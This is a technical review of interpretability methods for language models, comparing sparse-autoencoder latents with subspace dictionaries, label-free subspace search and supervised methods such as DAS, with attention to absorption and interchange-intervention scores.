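Editing an SAE latent moves an activation along one line, while DAS swaps a whole subspace. If that difference causes the gap, a dictionary made of subspaces should narrow it without labels. Such dictionaries usually show less absorption than ordinary SAEs, and one label-free subspace method beats SAE latents on MIB. Labeling a few concepts also improves control over them. But nobody appears to have compared DAS with an unsupervised subspace of the same size, so the effect of using subspaces is hard to separate from the effect of labels.

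### A dictionary of blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi, who proved the theorem on fragmented dictionaries, designed the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) to avoid fragmentation. It replaces single latents with groups, each with $r$ encoder directions and $r$ decoder directions. It rebuilds an activation $h$ in three steps:

1. For each group $k$, compute $r$ numbers, $p_k = E_kh$. Unlike ordinary latent values, they can be negative.
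2. Keep the $s$ groups whose lists of numbers have the greatest length $\|p_k\|_2$, and set the others to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining list by the group's decoder block $D_k$, and add up the results.

Suppose each group has two numbers and only one group may stay active. If the groups' values are $(3, 4)$, $(4.5, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, their lengths are 5, 4.5 and 1.4. The first group stays active because it has the greatest length, although the second contains the largest single number. A group counts as one active group whether it uses one number or both, so a single group can represent the circle of weekdays.

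The training loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\|h_i-\hat h_i\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_k\|D_kE_k\|_*.$$

The matrix $D_kE_k$ maps an activation to the group's contribution to the reconstruction. Its nuclear norm, $\|D_kE_k\|_*$, is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the group passes on each of its dimensions. The penalty shrinks every singular value, so a dimension remains only if it reduces the reconstruction error enough. A group with room for six dimensions could therefore use only two.

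In practice, the penalty adjusts the rank only partly. On artificial data with known features, it lowered the effective rank of groups representing one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which left about three spare dimensions that could hold other content. Groups for eight-dimensional features correctly stayed at about 8.

Dalili and Mahdavi analyse a simple case in which the data contain one feature, spread evenly over a sphere. They prove that if the penalty is small enough, every solution that minimises the loss assigns almost all of the feature's values to one group that spans the feature's subspace. The proof does not cover activations that combine many features.

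### Less absorption, but more reconstruction error

For GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi trained a SASA with 4,096 groups of width six, 20 of them active at a time. This matches SAEs with 24,576 latents and 120 active. They measured absorption on first letters and on ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours. The scores, in percent, were:

| Test | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
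|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption, first letters | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 11.3 |
| Absorption, concept families | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Model's predictions preserved | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 |
| Activity predicted from a written description | 86.3 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 83.2 |

Another test measured how well a classifier could identify which member of a family was present from units that detect the family. For example, it had to distinguish Monday from Thursday using one SASA group that detects weekdays. Averaged over the families, accuracy was 86.2% with one SASA group and 68.9% with up to six latents from the best SAE. With up to 24 decoder directions, accuracy was 94.8% for SASA and 86.7% for the SAE.

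The shape of the dictionary seems to matter for concept families. When Dalili and Mahdavi cut the group width from six to two, absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best SAE's rate. The result for first letters is less stable. With 60 active numbers instead of 120, BatchTopK had slightly less absorption than SASA (9.1% against 10.7%), and TopK also did better than SASA in a dictionary half as wide.

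SASA also damages the model's predictions about four times as much as BatchTopK does, measured by the shortfall from 100%, so its reconstruction error could limit a swap in MIB.

In Mistral-7B, mean first-letter absorption was 25.9% with SASA and 66.1% with a published SAE. But the SAE had 285 active latents, while SASA had 80 active numbers. In GPT-2, absorption usually rose with the number of active latents, so this mismatch may account for some of the difference in absorption.

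### Steering with a group, and swapping one

In one causal test, Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral-7B prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on" and removed the part of the activation at "Monday" that lay in the weekday group's subspace. This lowered the total probability of all weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%, while removing the part in a random subspace of the same size had no effect. None of their causal tests is an interchange intervention.

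They then replaced the weekday with an unrelated noun and added the group's average weekday vector. At twice its normal strength, the vector raised the probability of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. The model evidently uses something in the group's subspace. But the measure counts every weekday as a success, so it can't show whether a swap would change the model's prediction from Monday to Thursday.

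A proper swap would be easy to run. If group $k$ is active on both inputs, and we ignore the normalization that SASA applies to its inputs, replacing its numbers and keeping the base's reconstruction error gives

$$h' = h_b + D_kE_k(h_s-h_b).$$

This is the DAS formula with $D_kE_k$ in place of the projection $P$. If training had made $D_kE_k$ a projection onto the plane of weekdays, SASA and DAS would make the same edit.

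A group may contain more than one variable. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, and one in Mistral-7B responds to cities, countries and continents. Swapping the whole Mistral-7B group could change a city's country along with its continent, and swapping only some of its coordinates might not prevent this. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't provide meaningful axes inside it.

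### A small dense path beside the latents

Another option is to keep ordinary latents but stop asking them to represent everything. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, add a small linear path beside the SAE:

$$\hat h = BAh + \text{SAE output}.$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the activation to a few numbers, 24 in the main experiment, and $B$ maps them back. These numbers have no sparsity penalty, so this path can carry content that is present on nearly every token. The tests used BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B.

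The path mainly absorbed the largest principal components and a few unusually large activation entries. The SAE then had up to 84% fewer dense latents, which Sun and colleagues had traced to real structure in the activations. At the same sparsity, the remaining latents did better at detecting concepts and on a test of how perturbing a chosen concept affects probes.

The model's predictions depend heavily on the absorbed content. Removing it multiplied the next-token loss by 7.5, while removing the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the path multiplied the loss by 2.9. Removing the 24 largest principal components multiplied it by only 2.8, even though they span almost the same subspace as the absorbed content. The small difference between those two subspaces must therefore be important, though it isn't obvious why.

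A test that classified exam questions by topic is more relevant to swaps. Removing 2,048 latents aligned with topics barely changed accuracy, whereas removing the dense component reduced it from 98.7% to chance. A mask that swapped the 2,048 latents would therefore probably leave much of the old topic behind.

However, moving a variable into the dense path doesn't isolate it. For any invertible 24-by-24 matrix $R$, replacing $A$ with $RA$ and $B$ with $BR^{-1}$ leaves the path's output unchanged, so reconstruction does not determine the axes. A mask over the 24 numbers could have the same problem as one over the neurons in the rotated "p and q" network. DAS could search for the right rotation within the path, but that would require labels again.

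The path also seems unlikely to capture the position of the correct option. That variable matters only in multiple-choice questions, so it has little chance of being among the largest directions in general text. The path could still help indirectly if the latents it frees from dense content learn to represent that position.

### Finding the subspaces without labels

SASA and the dense path both learn by reconstruction. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead introduces neighbour distance minimization (NDM), which searches for a rotation that divides activation space into independent parts. Like DAS, NDM learns orthogonal directions, but it uses no causal model or target answers.

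We can see why this can work in the "p and q" network. The rotation mixes p and q, so along either neuron, the activation for each of the four possible inputs is 0.34 away from its nearest neighbour. Once we undo the rotation, the first coordinate depends only on p. The two inputs with p = 1 then share one value on that coordinate and the two with p = 0 share another, so every distance to a nearest neighbour is zero. The same is true of the second coordinate and q. Minimizing these distances therefore finds the direction that DAS finds with labels.

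For larger models, NDM starts with many small subspaces of equal size and trains the rotation to reduce the total distance between neighbours within them. During training, it estimates the mutual information between subspaces, which measures how much one reveals about another, and merges pairs until none exceeds a threshold.

Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces in GPT-2 Small on five pieces of information, such as the previous token, that earlier research had located in the model. For each one, they swapped in one subspace at a time from a prompt where that information differed. They calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all the effect. The average was 0.71 for NDM, 0.56 for clusters of SAE latents and 0.21 for random subspaces.

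NDM's lead over the SAE clusters comes almost entirely from adjusting the effects for the size or variance of each subspace. The 0.71 average combines adjusted and unadjusted scores. On the unadjusted scores alone, NDM averages 0.69 and the clusters 0.68, and the clusters do better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also report NDM's scores at the settings that did best on these same tests. The results show that label-free subspaces can concentrate a variable, but they are weak evidence that NDM does this better than grouping SAE latents. A high Gini coefficient also doesn't guarantee that the swap produces the right answer.

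A test in Qwen2.5-1.5B comes closer to measuring cause and isolation. The prompt contains the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about the field of the prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". Huang and Hahn made two source prompts. The first uses an invented name throughout, which disrupts recall, and the second changes only the first mention of the name, which disrupts copying. Swapping in one 256-dimensional subspace from the first source made the model always copy, while swapping it in from the second did not change how often the model recalled "Physics". A 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not recall. In Gemma-2 2B, some subspaces were similarly selective.

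NDM looks less promising for cities. It searches for independent subspaces, but a city's country determines its continent, so the subspaces for country and continent would share a lot of information and NDM might merge them. Labels let DAS search for the continent alone despite this overlap. NDM would have a better chance of separating the position of the correct option from the letter beside it, since the two can vary independently, if it were trained on enough multiple-choice questions.

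Of the label-free subspace methods in this section, only that of Shafran and colleagues has MIB scores. It models activations as a mixture of regions,

$$p(h) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}\big(h;\ \mu_k,\ W_kW_k^\top+\Psi\big),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of region $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre, and the columns of $W_k$ are the few directions along which activations in that region vary. $\Psi$ accounts for independent noise. The method's lead over SAE latents may not come from its subspaces, though. It also has region centres and no sparsity penalty on individual latents, and either of these could explain the improvement.

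### Latents tied to named concepts

If researchers know which concepts they want to control, they can reserve latents for them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, first train an ordinary SAE, then continue training with labels. In their simpler task, GPT-2 answers questions about invented people, each concerning one of six relations, such as birth date or university. The SAE has one reserved latent, or slot, for each relation and 10,000 free latents. The loss is

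$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\perp} + \lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}.$$

The alignment term rewards the correct slot for being the most active. $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ penalizes correlations between the slots and the free latents, to keep information about the relation out of the rest of the dictionary. The last term trains a small classifier to predict the answer from the slots alone. The labels come later because strong supervision from the start could make the assignment of relations to slots unstable.

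Yang and colleagues changed the slots to make the model answer as if the question concerned another relation, and succeeded 94.8% of the time. In a harder task with 20 relations and two-step questions, swaps succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary SAE. However, success depended on how strongly they changed the slot, which researchers can't tune in an interchange intervention. The relation also corresponds to the attribute that a city question asks about, not to the continent or country itself, so the experiment doesn't test the variables on which SAEs trail DAS in MIB.

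The method needs a list of concepts in advance, and its training questions need labels for both the relation and the answer. DAS needs a target answer for each pair of prompts, which is closer to what an intervention test measures. Outside the labelled concepts, the free latents still learn from reconstruction and sparsity, and the added terms don't prevent them from splitting or absorbing other concepts. Yang and colleagues note that the one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from the supervision and need not reflect how the model organizes the relations.

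*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses weaker supervision, learning from changes in which several concepts may vary at once. The base and source prompts of an interchange intervention often differ in several concepts too, so these pairs could help train a dictionary before anyone specifies what each swap should do. The dictionary would still depend on the kinds of changes the researchers chose.

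### Using a dictionary to clean up a supervised vector

One can also start with labels and use the SAE only as a filter. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, do this for concepts such as sycophancy. They collect texts with and without the concept, find the latents that best distinguish the two sets, and multiply those latents' values by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100. They then decode, add back the reconstruction error, and compute a steering vector from the altered activations.

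If that vector is the difference between the two groups' averages, the procedure is equivalent to

$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j\in J}\big(\bar z_j^{+}-\bar z_j^{-}\big)\,d_j,$$

where $v$ is the original vector, $J$ is the set of chosen latents, and $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are a latent's average values with and without the concept. The noise in $v$ remains, but the added directions outweigh it. The labels also determine the weight of each decoder direction, which a mask in MIB can't set. The result is a supervised direction built largely from unsupervised parts.

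According to the abstract, this raised steering success by 4 to 16 percentage points across six concepts. But the full results for Llama-3.1 8B include a gain of only 2 points, which is a single response, since each concept had 50 test prompts. In Gemma-2 2B, seven of twelve comparisons improved, four stayed the same and one got worse.

Zhao and colleagues also tried up to 35 combinations of $m$ and the number of latents for each concept in Llama. If they chose the best combination using the test prompts, some of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

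Each concept required between 290 and 4,000 training examples. Researchers can reuse the SAE for any concept because it needs no new labels, but they must collect examples for each new concept. Like other steering results, these results are only weak evidence about swaps.

### Subspaces of equal dimension

To separate the effect of labels from the effect of using subspaces, researchers would need to compare supervised and unsupervised subspaces on the same variable, at the same layer and token, with the same number of dimensions. The position of the correct option in Gemma-2 is a good variable to test because DAS scores 93 with 16 dimensions at its best layer, while masked SAE latents score 65. Two groups of width eight from a SASA could supply the 16 dimensions. Researchers would use labels to choose the groups but not to change their directions, and would test random pairs of groups as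 a control.

In the closest existing result, Chang and colleagues' blocks of principal components nearly matched DAS, but the two methods did not have the same number of dimensions.

If the chosen SASA groups scored near 93, labels during training would be unnecessary for this variable, and the SAE's single directions would be a likely cause of its low score. If the groups scored near 65, subspaces alone would not be enough. DAS could then search for a 16-dimensional subspace inside ten promising groups, which together span at most 80 dimensions. This search would have at most 16 × 64 = 1,024 free parameters, compared with 36,608 in the full space. If DAS scored near 93 inside these groups but not inside ten random ones, that would mean the dictionary had captured the position but mixed it with other content.
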